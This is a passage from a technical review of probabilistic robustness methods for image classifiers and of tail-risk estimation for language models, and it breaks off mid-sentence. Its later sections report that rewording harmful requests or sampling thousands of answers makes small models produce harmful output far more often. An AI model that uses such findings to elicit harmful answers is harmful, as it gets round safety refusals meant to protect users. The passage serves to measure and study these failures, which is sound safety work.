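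The exponential can also overflow, because standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent $e^{t\ell}$ once $t\ell$ exceeds about 88. At $t=50$, the largest value Robey and colleagues tried, a loss of 1.8 is too high. Subtracting the highest loss before taking exponentials prevents the overflow, but it doesn't change the weights, so the instability remains.

The q-norm has a similar gradient, with weights proportional to $\ell^{q-1}$, but at large $q$ it requires path sampling. Rice and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 took about 500 gradient computations per image, while PGD with ten steps needs ten. Testing requires this computation only once per image, but training must repeat it at every update because the high-loss perturbations change as the network does.

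### Entropic training in PRASS

*PRASS* trains on the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which sets $t$ from a stated tolerance. For each image, it finds the best $t$, then updates the network with the tilted weights for that $t$. The paper describes the search for $t$ as convex. The formula for EVaR is convex in $1/t$ but not always in $t$. The minimum is easy to find in either case.

At small tolerances, EVaR loses the advantage that Zhang and colleagues see in it, which is that it reflects every draw and not just the tail. When $\rho M$ is below 1, the EVaR and CVaR of the $M$ draws both equal the maximum loss. The best $t$ for EVaR is then infinite, which puts all the weight on the draw with the highest loss.

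It is also unclear how strict the objective in *PRASS* is. Its definition of EVaR divides the averaged exponential by the tolerance, but its training objective divides by one minus the tolerance. If the losses were normally distributed, dividing by 1% would give the mean plus 3.0 standard deviations, while dividing by 99% would give the mean plus only 0.14, which is close to noise augmentation.

A second part of the method searches for a harmful perturbation distribution instead of fixing $P$ in advance. The search starts from a normal distribution. Each step draws $M$ perturbations, weights them by an increasing function of $e^{t\ell}$, and moves the centre of the distribution towards their weighted average. The function is capped so that one extreme loss cannot dominate the average. After $K$ steps, the network trains on the EVaR under the resulting distribution.

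This search uses only the values of the loss, not its gradient with respect to the image, so it also works for perturbations that have no usable gradient. It is weak for pixel noise because the centre can move only in directions that the draws cover, and 20 random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions capture about $\sqrt{20/3072}$, or 8%, of the length of the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that performance under EVaR should carry over well from training images to new ones. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the two that grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, while a known lower bound on the complexity of worst-case training grows with the square root of the number of input values. But their bound also grows exponentially with $t$ times the maximum loss. With $t=1$, a maximum loss of 10 and 50,000 training images, one of its two terms alone is about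 360 at 95% confidence. A loss capped at 10 can't produce a gap that large, so the bound gives no information in this case.

### Choosing the widest error region

Random draws limit all the methods so far, because no weighting can help with a failure that the draws miss. An attack finds failures easily, but without regard to how common they are. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) introduces AT-PR, which is meant to combine the two approaches.

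*PRBench* describes AT-PR as running PGD several times on each image from different starting points, which can produce different adversarial examples. The method searches around each one to find how far the region of errors extends before the network gives the right label again. It then trains on the example with the largest neighbourhood consisting entirely of errors. Removing the widest region of errors is meant to lower the local failure probability more than removing a narrow one, even if the narrow one has a higher peak loss.

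In high dimensions, a small difference in width makes a very large difference in volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball 1% wider than another has about 19 trillion times the volume. But the width of a neighbourhood is only a rough guide to the probability of a whole error region, because the region may extend much further in other directions.

If the decision boundaries near an image are flat, the widest neighbourhood lies behind the boundary closest to the image, which is also the one that random noise crosses most often. AT-PR then finds a good target, but an ordinary attack that looked for the nearest boundary would find the same one. AT-PR's extra search is useful when some error regions are narrow pockets, where a standard attack may find a high-loss point that random noise would almost never reach.

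### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT) begins with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, written in terms of the KL divergence between $P$ and a distribution that gives more weight to high losses. The intuition is that adversarial examples lie where the two overlap, so pushing the distributions apart should make these examples rarer.

The terms of the bound simplify to a much plainer statement. If $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss at which an error can occur, then

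$$1-p(x)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}}.$$

When a classifier errs, some wrong label is at least as probable as the right one, so the right label has a probability of at most one half and the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69. By Markov's inequality, a mean loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 7.2%. Improving this bound requires lowering the mean loss under random noise, which is what noise augmentation does.

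PAT estimates the gradient of this mean in a roundabout way. Instead of drawing perturbations from $P$, it aims to draw them from

$$Q(\delta)\ \propto\ P(\delta)\,e^{c\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)},\qquad c=0.42,$$

which makes high-loss perturbations more likely. It then weights each one by $e^{-c\ell}$, so the most extreme examples count least. The weights exactly cancel the preference for high losses. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with many perturbations of the same image, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the mean loss under $P$. In this ideal form, PAT would be an expensive version of noise augmentation, though perhaps with less sampling noise when rare failures contribute much of the mean.

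The actual algorithm instead generates only one perturbation per image and compares the weights across a batch of 256 images. A correct comparison would need an extra factor for each image, the average of $e^{c\ell}$ under $P$, which is too hard to compute. Without that factor, an image whose adversarial example has a loss of 10 would get 1.5% of the weight of one with a loss near zero, and the network would learn almost entirely from easy images. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace $c$ in the weights with $\beta=0.001$.

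With $\beta=0.001$, a loss of 10 reduces an example's weight by only 1%, so the weighting that distinguishes PAT from ordinary adversarial training nearly vanishes and no longer cancels the preference for high losses. The paper's appendix shows that, for large batches and exact samples from $Q$, the algorithm follows the gradient of a tilted loss with $t=c-\beta=0.419$. The data distribution also shifts slightly away from vulnerable images. The lower bound still holds with the tilted loss in place of the mean, but it is looser because the tilted loss is never below the mean.

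The samples are also inexact. PAT generates them by Langevin dynamics, a method that samples from a distribution by alternating gradient steps with random noise. It starts from a random image and takes 100 steps, each of which raises the loss and pulls the image back towards the original. With the paper's step size of 0.3, the standard formula for sampling from $Q$ requires noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times0.3}$, or about 0.77, but the experiments used 0.001.

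With so little noise, the procedure settles near a point where the gradient of the loss and the distance penalty balance. Under the paper's settings, the change to each pixel value there is about 0.7 times the gradient. In practice, PAT therefore resembles an attack that penalises distance from the original image but sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. Adding the correct amount of noise would not make PAT a better training method, because true samples from $Q$ would hardly resemble the original image. The distance penalty in the experiments corresponds to a $P$ with a standard deviation of 1.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

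### What each update costs

The table counts gradient computations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The times are for CIFAR-10, and all but the last come from *PRBench*, which used a ResNet-18.

| Method | Work per image and update | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 gradient computation | 3 |
| Noise augmentation | 1 | 3 |
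| PGD training, ten steps | 11 | 30 |
| CVaR | $TM$ forward passes, $M$ backward passes | 61 |
| Tilted loss | $M$ | not reported |
| PRASS | about $KM$ forward passes, then $M$ gradient computations | not reported |
| q-norm by path sampling | 500 or more | not reported |
| AT-PR | several attacks and a search around each result | 160 |
| PAT | 101 | about 420 |

The PAT time comes from Zhang and colleagues' own paper and a different computer, so it is only roughly comparable.

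Robey and colleagues claim that CVaR training takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. In *PRBench* it took 61 seconds, twice as long as PGD and about 20 times as long as ordinary training. That matches the time needed for 20 gradient computations per image with a single threshold step. Ten threshold steps would add 180 forward passes per image, raising the time to about 240 seconds if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

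How the training times compare depends partly on hardware. A graphics card can process the 20 draws of CVaR training in parallel, but it must run the steps of PGD one after another. On a card with spare capacity, CVaR training could be closer to PGD in speed, or even faster, despite needing more computation.

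## Do tail-trained networks beat adversarially trained ones?

In 2022, Robey and colleagues reported that CVaR training, which minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction of random perturbations, beat adversarial training on quantile accuracy. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten methods and tested them on uniform perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel and on PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Quantile accuracy at 1% | Accuracy under PGD |
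|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| q-norm | 85.07% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |

(DALE is an earlier adversarial training method by Robey and others.)

The CVaR network kept almost all the clean accuracy of ordinary training, but it classified fewer than 1% of images correctly under PGD attack. In quantile accuracy, it led PGD training by 6.2 percentage points and DALE by 5.7, so the paper's claim of a lead of more than six points over every other method does not hold for DALE.

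As the tolerance tightens from 10% to 1%, the tail-trained network's lead over ordinary training grows from 5.1 points to 9.4, but its lead over PGD training shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.2. Robey and colleagues' claim that the lead grows as the tolerance tightens therefore holds only against ordinary training. At a tolerance of zero the adversarially trained network must be far ahead, so the order reverses somewhere below 1%, though perhaps at a tolerance much too small to test.

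The other two intermediate measures, the tilted loss and the q-norm, did badly as training objectives. Both gave lower quantile accuracy than ordinary training, which reached 79.17%. Training with the q-norm also reduced clean accuracy by nine points and barely improved accuracy under attack.

CVaR training gained less on the other two data sets. On the house-number data set SVHN, it reached a quantile accuracy of 91.74%, compared with 89.92% for noise augmentation and 89.19% for DALE. On MNIST, its quantile accuracy was 98.54%, compared with 98.34% for PGD training, but its accuracy under attack was only 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for PGD. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on MNIST by only 0.2 points, so a tolerance can recover very little accuracy there.

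### A benchmark that finds the opposite

*PRBench* (November 2025, since revised) compares 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven data sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". They cautiously offer a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 look decisive. Under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel (about 8/255), the PGD-trained network has a quantile accuracy of 98.01% at a tolerance of 1%, compared with 94.90% for noise augmentation, 92.56% for CVaR and 89.82% for ordinary training.

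But the PGD-trained network mislabels 16% of the test images before any noise is added, so how can 98% of images pass? The answer is that Zhang and colleagues score probabilistic robustness only on the images that each network classifies correctly without perturbation. (Their accuracies under attack still use the whole test set.)

They call a network that keeps giving the same wrong label "robustly wrong" and argue that this is not meaningful robustness. They report that Robey and colleagues' code includes misclassified images, call this a potential inconsistency, and correct it in their own experiments.

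The argument applies to a score that compares each perturbed prediction with the network's own original prediction, not to the formula Robey and colleagues give, which compares it with the true label and so counts a stable wrong answer as a failure. Their published numbers fit the formula, since their PGD-trained network scored 82.32% and would have scored close to 98% if stable wrong answers had counted as successes.

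Zhang and colleagues also cite another paper's rule that a wrongly classified image should have a robustness of zero. That rule supports keeping the image in the average as a failure. Leaving it out favours networks with low clean accuracy.

Suppose network A labels 95 of 100 images correctly and 90 of those stay within the tolerance, while network B labels 84 correctly and 83 of those stay within it. If each network is scored only on the images it labels correctly, A gets 94.7% and B gets 98.8%, even though A has seven more images within the tolerance. B's score excludes the images it gets wrong, which are probably the hard ones.

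Scoring only the images a network classifies correctly without noise, instead of all images, is enough to reverse the 2022 result. Dividing quantile accuracy by clean accuracy in Robey and colleagues' table gives about 97.6% for PGD training and 94.4% for CVaR. Either convention is acceptable if clean accuracy is reported with it. A score on only the correctly classified images shows how far a user can trust a correct answer once noise is added, but not whether the training method lowers clean accuracy.

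### Counting every image

Multiplying the benchmark's scores by clean accuracy adds the misclassified images back as failures. The results below are this report's own calculations for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They slightly underestimate average-case robustness, because noise occasionally turns a wrong prediction into the right one.

| Training | Noise up to 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
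| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network is nine points more accurate than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eleven points, and better robustness to noise made up only two of them.

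Under uniform noise of 0.12 (about 31 brightness steps), the order reverses, and the adversarially trained network leads by 35 points. This may be because images that are safe from the attack are also safe from much larger noise. In the linear model, if the weights point in a random direction, an image that withstands every change of up to 8/255 is about 20 standard deviations from the boundary under this noise.

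However, this comparison puts noise augmentation at a disadvantage. All the training methods used a limit of 8/255, so test noise of 0.12 is nearly four times larger than anything the noise-trained networks had seen. Someone who expected that much noise would train on it. Even with the 8/255 limit, training on Gaussian noise beats adversarial training at 0.08 and 0.10 and ties with it at 0.12. The tie doesn't hold when the test noise is Gaussian, where adversarial training leads by 76.7% to 65.8% at 0.12.

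The reversal also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These had been pre-trained on other images. The same multiplication gives these results under uniform noise of up to 0.12.

| Transformer | Ordinary | Uniform noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 70.2% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| DeiT-Small | 81.4% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
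| ViT-Small | 81.7% | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| ViT-Base | 80.3% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| ViT-Large | 86.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

For ViT-Large, ordinary training outperforms PGD training even at the largest noise tested, and noise augmentation outperforms both. Training this network took 82 seconds per pass through the data with noise augmentation and 950 seconds with PGD.

### Was it the tail that helped in 2022?

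The same conversion works for quantile accuracy. For ResNet-18 at a tolerance of 1% and noise of up to 0.03, noise augmentation scores 89.4%, ordinary training 85.2%, CVaR 83.2% and PGD training 82.2%. The PGD figure is almost the same as the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues published, which is some evidence that the multiplication recovers their definition. Both studies used only 100 random draws per image, which is few for a 1% threshold.

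On these numbers, CVaR training still beats adversarial training, but by one point instead of six, and it does worse than ordinary training. It also does worse than noise augmentation on clean accuracy, on quantile accuracy and at all four noise levels, even though it takes twenty times as long to train. Losing to noise augmentation is a bigger problem for tail training than its smaller lead over PGD, because tail training was meant to improve on noise augmentation.

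The two studies disagree mainly about noise augmentation. It did no better than ordinary training on quantile accuracy in the 2022 study, but in the benchmark its results look very much like those of the winning CVaR network from 2022.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Quantile accuracy at 1% | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, 2022 | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Noise augmentation, *PRBench* | 94.2% | 89.4% | 0.1% |

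The resemblance may not be a coincidence. Robey and colleagues tried some training tolerances above 1, at which their algorithm amounts to noise augmentation with 20 draws per image. If cross-validation on CIFAR-10 selected one of these settings, the 2022 result did not come from training on the tail. It would still be unclear why their own noise augmentation did ten points worse, since using one draw per image instead of 20 should not make that much difference.

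The entropic version of tail training is harder to rank against adversarial training. In *PRASS*, Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed other robust training methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they do not intend it to replace adversarial training. The benchmark groups it with CVaR training and gives no separate scores for it.

### From 42% under one attack to zero under another

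The benchmark's CVaR network showed no worst-case robustness under attacks stronger than ten-step PGD. Under ten-step PGD itself, it kept 41.79% accuracy, not far behind the PGD-trained network's 50.86%.

| Attack | CVaR training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.79% | 50.86% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 33.45% | 49.46% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 0.00% | 49.18% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 46.34% |

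Harmful perturbations existed for every image, and PGD failed to find many of them. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually follows the gap between the network's raw output scores, so it still has a usable gradient where the cross-entropy gradient has almost vanished. This suggests that PGD failed because of the rounding problem that has made other defences look strong, although Zhang and colleagues don't diagnose the cause. When the number of steps doubled in the second row, the CVaR network lost eight points and the PGD-trained network only one, so the shorter attack had stopped well before doing all the damage it could.

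This matters for the claim that CVaR training covers the whole range from average case to worst case. Robey and colleagues support it with a plot in which a smaller training tolerance lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under PGD attack. Some of that rise could be the same illusion, and so could the 26% that their CVaR network kept on MNIST. A smaller training tolerance might also be why the benchmark's CVaR network has clean accuracy four points lower than theirs but a higher score under PGD.

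### Gaps between training and test images

Zhang and colleagues count better generalisation as an advantage of training on random perturbations. They measure the generalisation gap, a network's score on training images minus its score on test images. For probabilistic robustness at 0.03, the gap is 11.4 points for PGD training, 4.8 for noise augmentation and 3.9 for CVaR.

The benchmark seems to leave misclassified images out of its robustness scores but include them in its gaps between training and test scores. The PGD-trained network scores 99.63% on test images, so adding its 11.4-point gap would put its training score at an impossible 111%. If every image is counted, its test score is 83.5% and its training score is 94.9%, which matches the gap. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect ordinary mistakes on new images.

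The gaps between training and test accuracy under attack can also mislead. PGD training has a gap of 25 points, while ordinary training has a gap of zero only because an attack defeats the network on training and test images alike. Zhang and colleagues add up seven measures into a composite score that rewards smaller gaps, so a network with no worst-case robustness gets the best possible score on that measure. Adversarial training methods still rank highest in the composite. Two of the other measures favour these methods by scoring probabilistic robustness only on correctly classified images.

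The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the difference. Its upper bound on the gap for adversarial training contains a term that doesn't shrink as the number of training images grows. The bound for CVaR training lacks this term because the loss being minimised is smooth enough. A larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger gap, though, and the measured gaps vary a lot among adversarial methods. One method, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, has a gap of only 5.3 points, but its clean accuracy is low, at 74%.

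### Attacks aimed at common failures

AT-PR runs several attacks and trains on the one with the widest region of errors around it. In the benchmark, its clean accuracy is 86.35%, compared with 83.83% for plain PGD training. Counting every image, it scores 86.1% at noise of 0.03 and 82.4% at 0.12, about three points more than PGD training at both. However, its accuracy under AutoAttack is two points lower, and it takes five times as long.

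A much simpler change, KL-PGD, achieves slightly more. Zhang and colleagues built this variant to find out which part of adversarial training matters. Its attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and the network then trains on the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03, all images | Noise up to 0.12, all images | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
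|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.83% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.34% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 44.01% | 160 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 44.77% | 27 |

KL-PGD is at least as good as AT-PR in every column and takes a sixth of the time, so it is doubtful that searching for the widest region is worth the extra time. On this network, KL-PGD comes closest to serving both purposes, but at 0.03 it is still six points behind noise augmentation.

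AT-PR's advantage over PGD training did not appear in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT), a later paper from September 2026 that includes both among its baselines. AT-PR has lower accuracy than PGD training on clean inputs and under attack, and the two are level under noise of 0.1. Rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain this result, since Xingyu Zhao and Siddartha Khastgir co-wrote the AT-PR paper, the benchmark and the PAT paper.

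The PAT results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are as follows. CLP is an adversarial method that trains on clean images and penalizes changes in the network's output under attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
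| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PAT is 0.3 points more accurate than PGD training at noise of 0.1 and 3.6 points more accurate at 0.2 (about 51 brightness steps). Under attack, it is 13.3 points less accurate, a loss of more than a quarter of PGD training's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call this a "nominal decrease" and say their theory predicts it, because PAT gives extreme examples less weight.

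The scores under noise are higher than the clean accuracies, so they must leave out misclassified images here too. If those images are counted as failures, CLP scores higher than PAT at noise of 0.1 (79.4% to 78.8%), and PAT scores higher at 0.2 (66.5% to 65.6%).

PAT looks better on CIFAR-100. With the same architecture, it scores 59.78% at noise of 0.2, compared with 46.90% for PGD training, and loses only five points under attack. But TRADES, an older method that also penalises changes in the output, reaches 56.24% and is more accurate under attack than either.

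The baselines include neither noise augmentation nor CVaR training. Since PAT in its ideal form is a more compute-intensive version of noise augmentation, comparing the two would show whether PAT is useful.

Zhang and colleagues tested the weighting that sets PAT apart from ordinary adversarial training. Removing it from a larger CIFAR-100 network lowered the score at noise of 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98%, but removing it from ResNet-18 made no difference. Adding it to PGD training helped on CIFAR-100 but made ResNet-18 slightly worse at every noise level on CIFAR-10.

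One result in this test is hard to credit to the weighting. A large CIFAR-10 network trained on single-gradient-step attacks had 0.00% accuracy under PGD without the weights and 42.63% with them. But the paper's settings make the weights nearly equal for all examples, and single-step adversarial training is known to collapse suddenly in some runs, so the likelier explanation is that the unweighted run collapsed and the weighted one didn't. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so a lead of a percentage point or less over the other adversarial methods could be chance.

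## How are these measures used on language models?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text, called a prompt, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Testers change the prompt in ways that should leave the right answer the same, by rewording the question or putting it into a template with a different layout. Text has no counterpart to a limit of 8/255 per pixel, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

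The model's output can also be random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. If a setting called temperature is zero, it always picks the most probable token, and if the temperature is one, it samples a token according to the computed probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can produce a thousand harmless answers and one harmful one, so even an unchanged prompt has a local failure probability.

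### Quantiles over prompt templates

Layout alone can matter a great deal. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cite earlier work in which subtle changes of template moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. They propose reporting quantiles over many templates instead of a score for one. With $Y_{ij}=1$ if the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 otherwise, each template has a score

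$$S_i=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}Y_{ij},$$

and the quantiles of these scores describe the model. They read the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such skill might get.

This measure averages accuracy over questions for each template, then takes quantiles across templates. The quantile accuracy in the image papers instead looks at the perturbations of each input first, then averages over inputs. If a model failed a different tenth of the questions under each of ten templates, its accuracy would be 90% under every template, so every quantile would be 90%, even though it would fail each question under one of the templates.

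Running 100 templates on a whole benchmark takes 100 times the work of running one. Their method, PromptEval, runs only a small, balanced selection of the pairs and estimates the rest. In its simplest form it assumes

$$\Pr[Y_{ij}=1]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how good the template is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. Educational testers use the same formula for pupils and exam questions. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, PromptEval estimated the quantiles over 100 templates accurately from as many runs as two templates would need, or 2% of the total.

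The formula implies that the same template is best for every question. This may make $S_i$ only slightly less accurate, because errors on single questions can cancel in the average, but it makes this version unsuitable for finding the template that causes a language model to fail on a particular question.

### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, followed the same order of steps as the image tests. They had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each request in a small benchmark of everyday tasks, then corrected the rewordings by hand. A version of GPT-4 compared each model's answers with its own and estimated how likely the model's answer was to be better. For each request, they recorded the average, worst and best result over the original wording and the ten rewordings, then averaged each of these figures over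 all requests.

| Model | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% |

As with image networks, the ranking of the models depends on the measure. Gemma-7B leads on the average and Llama-70B on the worst wording, though by less than a point. Mistral is well ahead of the smallest Gemma model on the average but no better on the worst wording.

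The worst of eleven results is low whenever results vary, whatever the cause, so the large gaps between worst and best may be less alarming than they look. Llama-70B's results for one request had a standard deviation of 15.6 points. If they were normally distributed, the worst of eleven would average 4.4% and the best 53.9%, a slightly wider gap than the measured one. Some of the variation may come from chance in the answers or in the judge's marks, not from the wording.

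Their comparison between models doesn't rule this out. Cao and colleagues found that the worst wordings differ from model to model, with moderate agreement within a model family and much less across all seven models. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.5 when there are two and 0.14 when there are seven. The measured values were 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models, and both correspond to an average correlation between models of only about 0.1. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13% of requests, compared with 9% expected by chance. Either each model has its own weak wordings, or much of the difference between wordings is noise. Asking for many answers to each wording would show which explanation is right.

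### Many answers to one prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for harmful answers. They gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests and used an automatic judge to decide whether each answer was harmful. The table compares one answer at temperature zero with 10,000 answers at temperature one.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
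|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are level on single answers but ten points apart after 10,000 answers. This is a worst-of-$k$ test with a very large $k$, so the results are sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers, those errors alone would put 63% of requests in the last column. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

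Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They draw answers from a copy of the model that they have altered to give harmful answers more readily, and then correct for the alteration. If $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the copy's answers, and $h(a)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{model}}(a_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(a_i)}\,h(a_i).$$

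A harmful answer that is 200 times as likely from the altered copy as from the original model counts as one two-hundredth of a failure. Unlike with images, the tester doesn't need to know where the failures are, because the altered copy produces them. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

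A probability for each prompt makes it possible to measure the effect of wording. Another model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without being told to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Even if the other 24 never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 25 would be 0.8%, about 8,000 times the original probability.

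The lowest of these estimates are uncertain, because 10,000 plain samples are too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. The high ones are easier to trust, since plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers. So, at least in small models, the effect of wording on harmful answers is much too large to be noise.

### Rare outputs over random prompts

A tester can instead fix the model at temperature zero and draw the prompts at random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how likely a random prompt is to make a model output one particular token. Wu and Hilton used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. For each combination, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true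 probabilities and kept 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

They compared four methods.

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses the gradient to find which tokens in the prompt tend to raise the target's score, and draws those tokens more often. It chooses each position separately.
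- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high target score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't search for prompts that produce the target. It records the model's internal state just before the output for each of $n$ random prompts and splits it into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target. Joining every first part to every second part gives $n^2$ artificial states, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share that would output the target.
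- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads off the chance that the gap closes.

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD. QLD beat the normal curve, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The importance-sampling method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

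Wu and Hilton remain interested in the methods that importance sampling outperformed. Importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that causes the output, which may be impossible. For example, if a model computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives its probability directly. Training a network to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, while an estimate that needs no examples could lead to a new kind of training.

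The ranking depends on the scoring, too. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned zero. Each method's estimates were therefore adjusted before scoring with a fitted formula that replaces zeros with a small positive number. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

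Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, rescored the same benchmark without that adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. The main comparison was then between QLD and their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal states. Splitting matched or beat QLD when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more, because QLD tends to overestimate. This bias comes from treating its two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Splitting has a similar weakness because it draws states from a fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit.

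The reference values are also imprecise for rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring harmful answers by commercial systems than work on single tokens from a four-layer model. It estimates how often severe behaviour occurs under a stated distribution of prompts, for ten open-weight models and some commercial ones that outsiders can only query. Its estimates agree closely with plain sampling where both were practical, but the paper has no such check for much rarer behaviour and limits its claims accordingly.

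### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

All these methods estimate a probability under conditions the tester can sample. A developer may want to know instead what will happen when users send far more queries than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, address this with what they call the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It is the local failure probability again, with the randomness in the answer. They forecast three quantities for $n$ queries:

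- the highest elicitation probability among them,
- the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is one minus the quantile accuracy at tolerance $\tau$,
- the chance of at least one unwanted answer if the model answers each query once.

All three depend mainly on the few riskiest queries. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line when $\psi$ is high:

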